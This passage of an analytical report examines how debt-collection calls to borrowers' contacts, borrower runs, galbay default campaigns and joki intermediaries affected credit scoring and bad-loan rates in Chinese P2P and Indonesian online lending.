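P2P platforms also asked borrowers for proof of their creditworthiness, and some of it misled investors. Hu, Li and Shi (2019), in *Adverse Selection in Credit Certificates*, studied Renrendai, one of the largest platforms, which encouraged borrowers to obtain credit certificates. Loans with more certificates had higher default rates but still attracted investors. Ant's certificates for Huabei seemed to work better, but Ant chose whose credit limit to raise, while on Renrendai weaker borrowers may have had the most reason to collect certificates.

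The 2017 rules required lenders to be careful with "data-driven" risk models and not to conceal bad loans in any way. Han Kun Law Offices' *New Cash Loan Rules Issued, a Deathblow to the Industry?* (2017) attributes the warning to problems with the models and to many platforms advertising extremely low bad-loan rates. Those advertised rates are therefore poor evidence that the models worked.

### A lender that called its borrowers' friends

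The cash lender had few ways to make borrowers repay. Its loans were too small to justify going to court, and during the study it could not report defaults to the central bank's credit registry. In October 2015 it began to use its scoring data to collect debts, searching borrowers' call and text records for the relatives, friends and colleagues they were in touch with most. Liao and colleagues believe it was the first Chinese lender to do this.

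For three days after a missed payment, the lender texted and called borrowers to warn that it would tell these people. On the fourth day, about 200 collection agents began calling them. An agent would ask whether the person knew the borrower, say that the borrower was late repaying a loan, and ask them to urge the borrower to pay at once.

The researchers had records of 7,308 randomly chosen borrowers from October 2015 to March 2017. Of these, 3,101 had a loan that reached the collection stage. The average loan was 1,751 yuan (about $250) for just over six months. The agents reached the contacts of 75% of these late borrowers, and 38% of that group defaulted, meaning they had still not paid in full 60 days after the due date. Among late borrowers whose contacts were not reached, 60% defaulted.

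Comparing late borrowers who were called with those who were not makes the calls look more effective than they were. An algorithm ranked late borrowers each morning by how likely they were to repay, and agents called from the top of their lists. They rarely finished, so the people they did not call were mostly the worst risks.

Liao and colleagues therefore looked at borrowers near the point where agents stopped for the day, since whether those borrowers' friends received a call depended largely on when an agent went home. They did not know which agent had made which call, so they used the time of day to approximate that point. They compared the 713 borrowers whose contacts nobody had reached with the 694 whose contacts agents had reached after 4pm, controlling for loan size, credit rating and other traits. The calls raised the default rate by 5.9 percentage points, or by 14.3 points when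 they counted only calls made after 10pm. These are increases of 10% and 25% relative to the 60% default rate without a call. A second method, which matched each borrower whose contacts had not been reached with similar borrowers whose contacts had, gave an estimate of 11.6 points.

| Borrowers | Effect of the calls on default (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Loans made October 2015 – August 2016 | +10.6 |
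| Loans made September 2016 – March 2017 | No significant effect |
| Men | +12.8 |
| Women | +3.4 (not significant) |
| Rated A | +33.1 |
| Rated B | +35.0 |
| Rated F | −27.8 |
| Had shared their Taobao account | +24.5 |
| Had not shared it | −14.6 |

The researchers attribute the increase to retaliation. Borrowers had agreed to let the lender use their data for "credit evaluation and other business purposes" and tell third parties about late payments, but few expected it to call their mothers and bosses. In mid-2016 newspapers reported the suicides of students who had borrowed from such lenders, and the calls became widely known. The effect disappeared for loans made after that summer, when the calls no longer surprised borrowers. People with good ratings reacted most, perhaps because they could borrow elsewhere and had less to lose by falling out with this lender.

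Another possible explanation is that borrowers have less reason to pay once their friends know about the debt, because the lender has already carried out its threat. Liao and colleagues reply that this should affect women more, since other studies find that they value privacy more, and that the effect should have grown stronger after the newspaper reports. Instead, they found that the effect was smaller for women and weakened after the reports. Friends might also have become less willing to lend the borrower money. Against this, the researchers cite borrowers' Taobao records, which showed that spending fell by a third in the month they fell behind but that the calls made no further difference. This argument is weaker because shopping is an indirect measure of whether someone can still borrow from a friend.

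The method has a weakness that could exaggerate the effect. A borrower who paid on the fourth morning, before an agent reached them, might be counted as not called. The borrowers called late in the day would then be only those who still had not paid. This would also make the estimate grow as the cut-off moved later, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that their comparison is improving. The 10pm comparison includes at most 113 called borrowers. The estimates for A-rated borrowers also depend on an unusual group, because agents would normally have called safe borrowers early in the day.

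### Why a threat can work when the call does not

According to Liao and colleagues, an experiment on a Chinese P2P platform by Brusa, Luo and Fang, reported in *The Power of Non-Monetary Incentive*, found that threatening to tell a borrower's friends reduced default, and Diep-Nguyen and Dang found the same. Dai and others, who describe digital footprints as a kind of collateral, also found that people repay more reliably when they expect to be shamed this way.

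These results can all be right, because the studies measure different moments. A threat to call gives borrowers something to protect by paying, but the call itself takes that away and may also make them angry. The cash lender's records fit this explanation. In the second half of the period, when borrowers knew what to expect, more of them paid during the three days of warnings. Borrowers would have no reason to believe the threat if the lender never called, and Liao and colleagues could not estimate how much default the threat prevented, so they do not conclude that the tactic lost the lender money.

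Dai and others also studied the calls themselves, but they did so by comparing borrowers who had given the lender their contacts with borrowers who had not. People who hand over their contacts may already intend to repay, which may explain part of the difference between the groups. Studies that Liao and colleagues review found that gentler methods, including positive reminders and pleasant personal calls, also helped to prevent default.

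### What the calls did to the scores

The lender used its predictions of who would repay to decide whose friends to call, and the calls changed who repaid. The calls are estimated to have raised defaults among late borrowers rated A and lowered them among those rated F. Suppose, using invented baselines, that 20% of the A group and 70% of the F group would default without calls. If agents called the contacts of both groups, the estimates imply default rates of about 53% and 42%, which would make the A-rated borrowers the worse risks. The lender's data contain some evidence of such a reversal. Among late borrowers whose contacts the agents had reached, those rated F were less likely to default than those rated A, after adjusting for loan size, age and other traits.

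The model degraded even though nobody had altered any data to game it. If the lender retrained on these records, the new model would not separate borrowers' own risk from their reaction to the collection agents. Its predictions would then be wrong in the opposite direction once borrowers expected the calls and stopped reacting to them.

The lender's records would also have made the tactic look effective, since default was 22 points lower among people whose friends it had called. That was mainly because the algorithm had picked people who were likely to pay. A manager who relied on the figure would have used the tactic more on the safest borrowers, where it seems to have done the most harm. A lender that left some names off its call lists at random would have noticed the problem.

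Other lenders used harsher methods. Fortune (2016) described a platform that published borrowers' personal information. In April 2017 regulators warned that fear of violence often led defaulters to take out new loans to repay old ones, according to Caixin's *Loan Sharks Targeted as Problems Mount* (2017). Harsh collection can therefore make a lender's figures look better, because borrowers repay that lender with money borrowed from another.

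### Borrowing across platforms and false applications

As in Kenya, refinancing made unreliable borrowers look reliable as long as someone would lend to them. The 2017 rules banned online small-loan companies from lending to people who would use the money to repay other loans, and from adding to the debts of people who had borrowed on several platforms. They also barred lenders from encouraging people to borrow too much. The rules are evidence that regulators were worried about these practices, but not of how common the practices were.

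The legal limit on interest may itself have caused some defaults. In a KrASIA opinion article, *Collapse of China's disgraced P2P sector offers important lessons*, a debt-collection executive calculated that a platform lending 5,000 yuan for three months needed about 1,250 yuan in interest to break even, or roughly 100% a year. At the legal limit of 36%, it would receive 450 yuan. If that is right, lenders that obeyed the limit had to turn away their riskiest customers, and any of those customers who depended on new loans to repay old ones would have had to default.

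There is much less evidence about organised groups that helped applicants pass lenders' checks. The same executive complains of "loan cheats" who joined journalists and late payers in a campaign against lenders, but gives no figures and had an interest in blaming borrowers. Sellers of fake personal details around Sesame Credit offered this kind of service, but their existence doesn't show that it worked. Some platforms also invented borrowers. Huang lists false information about borrowers among the frauds that regulators investigated, so a platform's loan records might contain people who never existed.

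### Defaulting because the lender may fail

In the summer of 2018, regulators found that some borrowers had stopped paying in the hope that their platform would collapse before it could collect. *Borrower runs* (Bond and Rai, 2009) had already described how this happens in microfinance, where lenders make small loans to poor people and rely on the promise of another loan to get their money back. That promise gives borrowers little reason to repay if the lender is about to close, and whether it closes depends on how many of them repay.

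Suppose each borrower owes 100, and being able to keep borrowing is worth 150 to them if the lender survives. The lender's chance of surviving rises steadily from 20% if nobody repays to 100% if everyone does.

1. If borrowers expect everyone else to repay, repaying is worth 150 and costs 100, so they repay.
2. If they hear that the lender is in trouble and expect nobody else to repay, repaying is worth only 30, so they default.
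3. They should default whenever they expect fewer than about 58% of the others to repay.
4. Each default takes money from the lender and makes it more likely to fail, which gives other borrowers a reason to default.

Both outcomes are self-fulfilling. To work out which one occurs, Bond and Rai assume that borrowers are slightly unsure how valuable future loans will be. In the example, borrowers repay only if future loans are worth at least 167. If the loans are worth between 100 and 167, everyone defaults, although they would all be better off if everyone repaid. Bond and Rai show that a lender can reduce the risk of mass default by holding more money in reserve, asking for smaller repayments or making its loans more valuable to borrowers.

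A shared credit record also gives borrowers a reason to repay, because it follows them after the lender has gone. In the example, if a bad record cost a defaulter more than 70, repaying would be the better choice even if nobody else repaid. Chinese P2P borrowers faced hardly any such penalty in 2018. The central bank's registry held no data from P2P platforms, and only two of the 1,645 platforms then operating were among the first 15 companies to sign up with Baihang, the new shared credit bureau.

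Regulators rushed to get P2P defaults onto borrowers' credit records. On 8 August 2018, they gave local authorities until midday the next day to list everyone who had defaulted on a P2P loan since the beginning of July. They planned to pass the names to the central bank's registry and to Baihang, according to Caixin's *China to Debt Dodgers* (2018). An unnamed researcher told Caixin that a surge in bad loans could make investors demand their money back.

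The notice is good evidence that some borrowers behaved this way, but not of how many did. The platform executives who complained about these borrowers also had a reason to blame them for the results of bad lending. Platforms were failing before the notice appeared, the economy was slowing and money was scarce, so some late payers could not pay. *Peer effects in the online P2P lending market* reports that default on Renrendai spread among peers, which fits the theory, but peers can also default together because they have lost the same kind of job.

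A scoring model cannot easily predict a borrower run, in which people stop repaying because they expect the lender to fail. It learns who repays when borrowers expect the lender to survive, and a run changes the behaviour of many borrowers at once, regardless of their phone records. A run may also change which borrowers are most likely to default. People with good credit can borrow elsewhere, so they lose the least when a platform closes and may be among the first to stop paying.

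### What brought the platforms down

Caixin's *A Run on Peer-to-Peer Platforms Shouldn't Be Possible* (2018) explains that investors on a true P2P platform get their money only when borrowers repay. They cannot withdraw early and have no claim on the platform, so a run should be impossible. But Chinese platforms competed for savers by promising to repay the principal even if borrowers defaulted. Huang writes that almost all of them did this by 2016, which effectively made them banks, often with small reserves and little skill in managing risk.

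When a platform guaranteed investors' money, a small rise in the default rate could ruin it. Suppose a platform has lent 1 billion yuan and holds 50 million in reserve. It can cover a default rate of 4%, but at 6% it is 10 million short, and investors who suspect this will try to withdraw their money first. This can happen even if the platform's model ranks borrowers as well as before. The guarantee also makes a bad model harder to discover, because investors who expect to be repaid regardless have little reason to ask how well the platform chooses borrowers.

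In July 2018, at least 165 platforms could not meet withdrawals, came under police investigation or had owners who disappeared, nearly three times as many as in June. Huang's figures cover 6,292 closures over the life of the market.

| Recorded reason for closure | Share |
|---|---|
| Owner chose to stop | 40.4% |
| Owner absconded | 19.4% |
| Liquidity problems | 18.5% |
| Stopped operating | 13.8% |
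| Fraud investigation | 6.3% |
| Changed business | 1.6% |

In about a quarter of the closures, the owner ran away or the platform was investigated for fraud. Scoring models did not cause those closures, though bad loans may have persuaded some owners to leave. Another 73% fall into the three categories where poor lending could have played a part, but the categories do not separate poor lending from investors' panic, competition or the government's decision to close the industry. Huang's comparison with other countries suggests that scoring was not the main problem. LendingClub and Prosper in the United States and Zopa in Britain also depended on judging strangers online, and they lasted longer without guarantees.

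Losses on bad loans can rise even when a lender's model is accurate, because the lender may accept riskier borrowers. Yoon, Li and Feng (2019), in *Factors affecting platform default risk in online peer-to-peer (P2P) lending business*, found that fierce competition led Chinese platforms to do this.

It is therefore impossible to say how much of the collapse scoring models caused, and nearly as hard to say how much borrowers' reactions caused. Liao and colleagues' results allow a rough guess about reactions at one cash lender. About 18% of the borrowers in their sample defaulted on the loan studied. If agents' calls to borrowers' contacts raised default by 5.9 to 14.3 percentage points among all borrowers whose contacts they reached, the calls would account for 2 to 4.5 of those 18 points. This assumes that the effect near the bottom of the agents' lists applied to all of these borrowers,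 and it leaves out the defaults that the threat of a call prevented.

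## Indonesian online lending and the movement not to repay

Indonesian borrowers have encouraged one another on social media to stop repaying lenders that are still in business, which they call *galbay*, short for *gagal bayar* (failure to pay). In China in 2018, by contrast, some borrowers stopped paying because they expected their platform to collapse. Bad loans in Indonesia have risen sharply since the movement became widely known. The share of outstanding online loans more than 90 days overdue, known as TWP90, passed the regulator's 5% threshold in September 2026.

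### How licensed and illegal lenders choose borrowers

Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) licenses and supervises online lenders. Their customers owed Rp106.48 trillion (about $5.9 billion) in September 2026, according to *Utang Pindar Warga RI Tembus Rp 106,48 Triliun* (Nugraha, 2026). From 2017 to November 2024, 97 licensed companies lent Rp978 trillion to 137 million people and businesses, according to *Pergeseran Budaya Hukum Masyarakat dalam Perkembangan Industri Fintech Lending di Indonesia* (Faradiba, Adarti and Marcandi, 2026), a study of how online lending has changed attitudes to the law. The 137 million probably includes many people more than once.

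OJK classes these lenders as P2P platforms, but banks supply 67% of the money, according to *Ini Kata AFPI Soal Lender Perbankan Dominasi Pendanaan di Fintech Lending* (Saputra, 2026), an article in the business newspaper Kontan. *Financial inclusion or digital illusion* (Iskandar, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a bank provides the capital and sets the criteria, and the platform screens the borrowers. Iskandar, who works for a bank, favours this because banks can absorb losses better than small savers. But the platform, which is closest to the borrower's data, may then lose little if a model is wrong.

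Licensed lenders increasingly rely on transaction records. In September 2026 Entjik Djafar, then head of the lenders' association AFPI, advised them to verify business borrowers' cash flow, adjust their models to transaction histories and use AI-based alternative scores (Saputra, 2026, *Mitigasi Risiko Kredit Macet Segmen UMKM, Fintech Lending Perlu Terapkan Upaya Ini*). Specialist firms can supply such scores. An OJK regulation (2025) defines alternative credit scorers as companies that process data other than credit records to describe a consumer's creditworthiness, condition or profile. Nailul Huda, an economist at the research group Celios, argued in July 2026 that platforms should already be looking at borrowers' incomes and repayment limits, which suggests that some were not.

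Faradiba and colleagues write that illegal lenders often don't check whether borrowers can repay, because they want more users. The Jakarta Post's *Rp 101 trillion fintech loans raise youth debt concerns* (2026) reports that many advertise on gambling sites and hide very high interest rates. Borrowers complain that these apps copy their contacts without consent and that collectors threaten to publish their photos. Such lenders use a phone's contents mainly as security for the loan, and they have little need to predict who will repay. The authorities have blocked thousands of these apps, but operators often return under new names.

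### What OJK allows lenders to do

OJK's main rules for licensed lenders are in its Regulation 40 of 2024 (OJK, 2024), which requires them to assess creditworthiness before they lend. OJK's circular *Penyelenggaraan Layanan Pendanaan Bersama Berbasis Teknologi Informasi* (2025) gives the details and replaces a circular from 2023. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) dates the new circular to 31 July 2025.

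**Phone data.** OJK (2025) confirms in its FAQ on the circular that licensed lenders may access only the camera, location and microphone on a user's phone. They therefore cannot use the call and text records from which Björkegren and Grissen built most of their indicators, or search a call log for a late borrower's friends the way the Chinese cash lender did. They can still see where a borrower goes, which Björkegren and Grissen considered hard to fake. According to RegAlert's summary of the rules, *Implementation of Information Technology-Based Crowdfunding Services*, the circular also covers which data lenders may use for scoring and how they may use emergency contacts.

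Among other conditions, borrowers must have an average gross income of at least Rp3 million (about $166) a month, according to OJK's abstract of the circular (OJK, 2025). They must prove it, for instance with a payslip or bank statement, and apply on their own device. The income rule protects people who could not afford a loan, but it also means licensed lenders get no new evidence on whether people who earn less would repay.

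OJK caps charges on consumer loans at 0.3% a day (Saputra, 2026, *OJK Sebut Penurunan Bunga Fintech Lending Bertujuan Kurangi Beban Biaya Borrower*). That is 9% for 30 days, or about 110% a year without compounding. The cap covers interest, administration fees and other costs, but not late penalties, certified electronic signatures or tax.

Lenders can still make a capped loan expensive through the repayment schedule. *Kata OJK Soal Skema Pembayaran Tadpole di Industri Fintech Lending* (Saputra, 2026) reports that "tadpole" schemes, which have large early instalments and small later ones, were still in use in October 2026. Suppose a loan of Rp1 million for 60 days costs Rp180,000, or 0.3% a day on the original sum. If the borrower repays everything at the end, the true cost is about 0.28% a day with compounding. If the borrower must pay Rp900,000 on day 15 and Rp280,000 on day 60, it rises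 to about 0.68%, because the borrower has most of the money for only two weeks. Someone who could have managed equal instalments may miss the first large one, and the lender's model will attribute the missed payment to the borrower's own risk, not to the schedule.

The 2023 circular let a person borrow through at most three platforms at once. This does little to stop refinancing, since a borrower who uses a second loan to repay the first has only one open. A limit on debt relative to income works better, because refinanced debt grows with each new loan. OJK is lowering that limit in stages from 2026, to 30% of income, according to VOI's *OJK to Apply a 30 Percent Loan Debt Ratio Limit in 2026* (2026). Lenders can apply the limit only if they can see one another's loans. AFPI runs a shared database for this, the Fintech Data Center, but in September 2026 Entjik was still urging platforms to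 use it more fully.

**Credit records.** Licensed platforms must also report to SLIK, OJK's national credit registry, under a separate 2024 regulation. OJK announced a change to SLIK on 13 April 2026 (OJK, 2026) and launched it on 6 July (OJK, 2026) to help small businesses and a programme to build three million homes. SLIK now displays only borrowers who owe at least Rp1 million (about $55), according to *Fresh credit scoring rules to ease loan disbursement* (2026) in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Iskandar cites a media report that 70% of would-be home buyers had failed credit checks because of their SLIK records, often over small arrears they had overlooked.

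The SLIK change limits what lenders can see, so it affects online loans even though platforms still report them. Someone on the minimum income who may spend 30% of it on repayments can owe at most Rp900,000 on a one-month loan. If that person has no other debt and defaults, SLIK will not show the default unless late penalties push the balance above Rp1 million.

The effect on loan stacking depends on whether OJK applies the threshold to a person's total debt or to each loan. Someone with three loans of Rp900,000 would stay visible under the first method, but all three loans would disappear from the database under the second. The Star describes a threshold for borrowers, while *OJK to exclude small loans from credit score database to ease homebuying* (Tasyarani, 2026) describes the exclusion of small loans.

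### Grievances, galbay groups and joki

Borrowers have good reasons to be angry. In the first three months of 2026 OJK received 8,917 complaints about fintech companies, more than about any other industry, and another 8,515 about illegal online lenders, according to Faradiba and colleagues. Some borrowers also have a legal case for not paying, because a contract with an illegal lender may be void. In 2023 Indonesia's communications minister said that people did not have to repay such lenders. Faradiba and colleagues argue that borrowers then wrongly applied this idea to licensed lenders, whose contracts are binding.

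Researchers collected 4,338 comments from four videos about online lending that the broadcaster TVOneNews posted on YouTube in 2023, and analysed 1,100 of them. The largest group, 514 comments, criticised the regulator and the state. Another 74 complained of intimidation by collectors, and 87 presented deliberate default as a protest. One commenter reasoned that lenders could not intimidate everyone if many people defaulted together. Because the researchers chose the comments for relevance and variety, these numbers do not measure public opinion, but the comments show that borrowers were discussing a collective refusal to repay by February 2024.

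Faradiba and colleagues report that by mid-2025 two Facebook groups for people defaulting on online loans had more than 20,000 and 10,000 members. They also report that groups on Facebook, Telegram, TikTok and YouTube taught people how to erase their digital traces and how to borrow from illegal lenders with no intention of repaying, which they think could count as fraud. Lenders treat this as an organised attack, and in June 2025 their association, AFPI, said it would work with the police against people who encourage default. Iskandar warns that defaulting also hurts the borrowers, who may be unable to get a mortgage or a job.

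The two groups alone could not have caused much of the rise in bad loans. If they had 30,000 different members and each refused to repay Rp5 million, bad loans would grow by Rp150 billion, raising TWP90 by about 0.14 percentage points. Many members may have joined only for advice because they had no money to repay. But videos reach far more people than the groups do, and their effect on repayment is unknown.

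Other borrowers pay a *joki*, a go-between who takes them through the process from registration to payout. *The Impact of Financial Access to Online Lending Adoption* (Hardiyanti, 2026), a thesis at Gadjah Mada University, studies joki in Facebook groups and discusses those who choose their clients, charge high fees and falsely claim to be legitimate. The thesis also uses Indonesia's national household survey, but the survey has no data on joki, so the thesis cannot show how common they are.

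A joki can learn faster than any single borrower what lenders reward, because each client's application is another test of the rules. Clients who hire one can then improve their data more easily than people who apply alone, and Frankel and Kartik's model predicts the most damage to a score in this situation. If the joki applies on their own phone, the lender will also link the joki's location and device to the client's repayment. OJK's own-device rule makes this harder, but a joki can still coach clients who use their own phones.

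### Why a shared refusal differs from gaming

When borrowers join a refusal to repay, the link between their data and repayment changes for many people at once, even though the data may be completely accurate. This differs from gaming a score, which changes the data itself and which the lender can counter by giving that data less weight.

Suppose 5% of a lender's low-risk group and 20% of its high-risk group normally default. If one in ten of the people who would have repaid now refuses, the default rates rise to 14.5% and 28%. The model still ranks the groups correctly, but the lender has set its prices for much lower losses. The low-risk group can also become the one that defaults more often. If refusal spreads mainly among heavy users of social media, and they are mostly in the low-risk group, 20% of those who would have repaid in that group might refuse, against 2% in the other. The default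 rates would then be 24% and 21.6%.

Refusal can also spread suddenly. Suppose each borrower owes 100, being pursued by collectors costs a defaulter the equivalent of 150, and the collectors can pursue 1,000 people. If 1,000 or fewer default, all of them are pursued, so defaulting costs more than repaying. If 2,000 default, each has an even chance of being pursued, and defaulting costs only 75 on average. Once more than 1,500 default, defaulting costs less than repaying. Past repayment data will contain no sign of this tipping point if refusals have never come near it. The theorem that retraining converges also assumes that borrowers respond gradually, which they do not here.

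Collectors can pursue only a limited number of defaulters at once, but a credit registry can list any number, so defaulting along with many others does not protect a borrower from a bad SLIK record. The July 2026 change removed this deterrent for people with small debts, who may be the hardest for collectors to pursue at a profit. Harsh collection is a poor substitute because it can itself provoke default, as it did among the Chinese cash lender's better-rated borrowers.

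A lender can retrain its model to account for refusals to repay only after it has lost money, because a 30-day loan can take four months to count as a default. If one in ten borrowers starts refusing and the lender lends 100 a month, it will lose an extra 40 before it can train on the first of these defaults. It could notice the change within about a month by tracking missed due dates, but these are an unreliable signal because many late borrowers eventually pay.

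If the refusal to repay fades, the retrained model will overestimate everyone's risk and reject people who would have repaid. Rejecting more applicants can also cause defaults among existing borrowers who were counting on another loan.

In November 2026 AFPI's new head, Kuseryansyah, responded to the rise in bad loans by urging platforms to tighten their credit scoring (Saputra 2026, *Angka TWP90 Fintech Lending Lampaui Ambang Batas Aman 5%, Ini Respons AFPI*). Tighter scoring would reduce future losses if lenders had been choosing the wrong borrowers, but it would not persuade existing borrowers to repay.

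### How far bad loans have risen

The table's figures for early 2024 come from Faradiba and colleagues, and those for both Marches come from The Jakarta Post. The April and May figures come from *TWP90 Fintech Lending Turun per Mei 2026, Risiko Kredit Macet Masih Mengintai* (Saputra, 2026). The figures for August and September, the latest month, come from *Lampaui Ambang Batas Aman, TWP90 Fintech Lending Jadi 5,36% per September 2026* (Saputra, 2026).

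| Month | TWP90 |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 2.94% |
| March 2025 | 2.77% |
| March 2026 | 4.52% |
| April 2026 | 4.62% |
| May 2026 | 4.42% |
| August 2026 | 4.73% |
| September 2026 | 5.36% |

The rate was slightly lower in March 2025 than in early 2024, when commenters were already proposing to default together, and almost all of the increase came after March 2025. Bad loans more than tripled, from Rp1.78 trillion in early 2024 to about Rp5.7 trillion in September 2026, while total loans grew by about three quarters.

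Slower lending accounts for roughly a third of September's 0.63-point increase in TWP90, though it was not enough on its own to push the rate above the 5% threshold. New loans cannot be 90 days overdue, so fast growth keeps TWP90 down. *Bad loans in P2P lending breaches OJK's 5% cap* (Tasyarani, 2026) reports that annual growth in outstanding loans fell from 22.07% in August to 17.02% in September. If loans had kept growing at August's rate and the overdue amount had been the same, TWP90 would have been about 5.14%.

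TWP90 also depends on how long lenders keep bad loans on their books. Suppose two lenders each lend 100 a month in one-month loans, and 1% is never repaid. If one keeps bad loans on its books until they are a year overdue, its TWP90 is 8%. If the other removes them when they are six months overdue, its TWP90 is 2.8%, even though the two have equally good borrowers and could be using the same model.

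Borrowers aged 19 to 34 held 50.69% of individuals' bad loans in September, according to *OJK* (Wibowo, 2026), a November article on the news site Okezone. In March their share of overdue loans was 48.65%. Young people may also hold about half of all loans, so these shares do not show that they are less likely to repay. If both figures applied to all bad loans, the overdue amount would have grown between March and September by about 30% among the young and 20% among everyone else. A refusal to repay limited to young people on social media would not explain the growth among everyone else.

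### Other explanations for the rise

Nailul attributes the September figure mainly to people's falling ability to pay. In July, Nailul had predicted that mass layoffs up to June might push TWP90 up again that month. But someone who lost a job in June would probably first miss a payment in June or July, which TWP90 would count from September or October, so layoffs fit September's jump better than a July one. Rising prices may also have strained household budgets. In its September release, *Kinerja dan Intermediasi Sektor Jasa Keuangan Terjaga Mendukung Akselerasi Pertumbuhan Ekonomi* (2026), OJK attributed pressure on global inflation to war in the Middle East and a long El Niño.

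Hardship and refusal to repay can overlap. Nailul also observed that borrowers now put everyday spending ahead of their instalments. Someone who has enough money for food or the repayment, but not both, is choosing to miss the repayment when they buy food, and reading galbay posts may make that choice easier.

The SLIK change took effect too late to have caused any new defaults counted in September's TWP90. A loan more than 90 days overdue at the end of September must have been due by about the start of July, before the launch on 6 July. The change might still have discouraged people who were already late from catching up, or influenced borrowers who had heard the April announcement. October's figure will be the first that can include people who stopped paying after the launch.

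The debt limit is a stronger candidate. OJK is tightening it during 2026, and borrowers who can no longer refinance may default. The slowdown in lending fits this, but lenders might also have slowed because they feared losses. It is also unclear how strictly OJK applied all its rules, because on 17 June 2026 it announced different treatment under certain rules for the group of financial firms that includes online lenders (OJK, 2026).

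Failures at a few lenders could raise the industry's TWP90 considerably. With loans at September's level, about Rp670 billion of additional bad loans would raise it from 4.73% to 5.36%. Faradiba and colleagues report that one licensed platform, Dana Syariah Indonesia, had not returned Rp1.2 trillion to its funders, and that another, Akseleran, faced possible defaults of Rp178 billion.

If OJK counted all of Dana Syariah's missing money as overdue loans in March 2026, it would make up about 1.2 of the 4.52 percentage points, and up to two thirds of the increase since March 2025. This is an upper limit, because money that funders cannot get back is not necessarily money that borrowers have failed to repay.

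OJK reported that 16 lenders had a TWP90 above 5% in July, the same number as in June (Saputra, 2026, *Per Juli 2026, Ada 16 Fintech Lending Dengan Angka TWP90 di Atas*). OJK asked them for corrective measures and can put them under intensive or special supervision. These lenders may hold most of the bad loans even if they are only about a sixth of all lenders, but the count does not show whether they do.

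Entjik reported in September 2026 that some small businesses were having trouble paying on time. TWP90 is based on the value of unpaid loans, not their number, so one unpaid business loan of Rp2 billion raises it as much as 1,000 unpaid consumer loans of Rp2 million. A few business defaults could therefore raise the rate even if most consumers paid as usual.

### Which records would separate these explanations

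All of these explanations predict that the industry-wide TWP90 will rise, so it cannot distinguish between them. However, they predict different patterns in the records of individual lenders.

| Explanation | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Weak incomes | Defaults rise at most lenders and in every score band, especially among people whose incomes fell first |
| Rule changes | Defaults rise from the date of a rule, mainly among people it stops from borrowing again |
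| Failures at single lenders | Bad loans jump at a few platforms and barely change at the typical one |
| Small-business loans | Business loans account for most of the rise |
| Shared refusal | Borrowers with steady incomes stop paying at about the same time, some without paying a single instalment, mostly at lenders named in galbay posts |
| Model failure | The score ranks borrowers less accurately than before, while lenders with similar customers and different models see no such change |

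A lender could look for the last pattern by using its saved scores to check whether the default rate had risen evenly across them or whether people with good scores had become as risky as people with bad ones. An even rise would point to falling incomes or a widespread refusal to repay, and the model could still be useful if the lender adjusted its predictions to the new overall default rate. If the scores had become worse at ranking borrowers by risk, the lender would need to find out whether borrowers had altered their data or whether refusal had spread mainly among people who used to pay.

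The lender could separate these two causes by looking at the data that applicants can change most easily. Gaming should shift that data before defaults rise, whereas a refusal to repay can leave it unchanged. If only joki clients altered their data, the shift should be concentrated among applications that share a device or location.

A lender that uses two versions of its model in the same month could also compare their results. If defaults rise equally among borrowers approved by the old version and the new one, the update did not cause the increase. Approving applicants at random would give the cleanest comparison.

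The necessary information is split among several organizations. OJK has each lender's TWP90, AFPI's database holds borrowers' histories across platforms, and only the lenders or their scoring firms have the original predictions.
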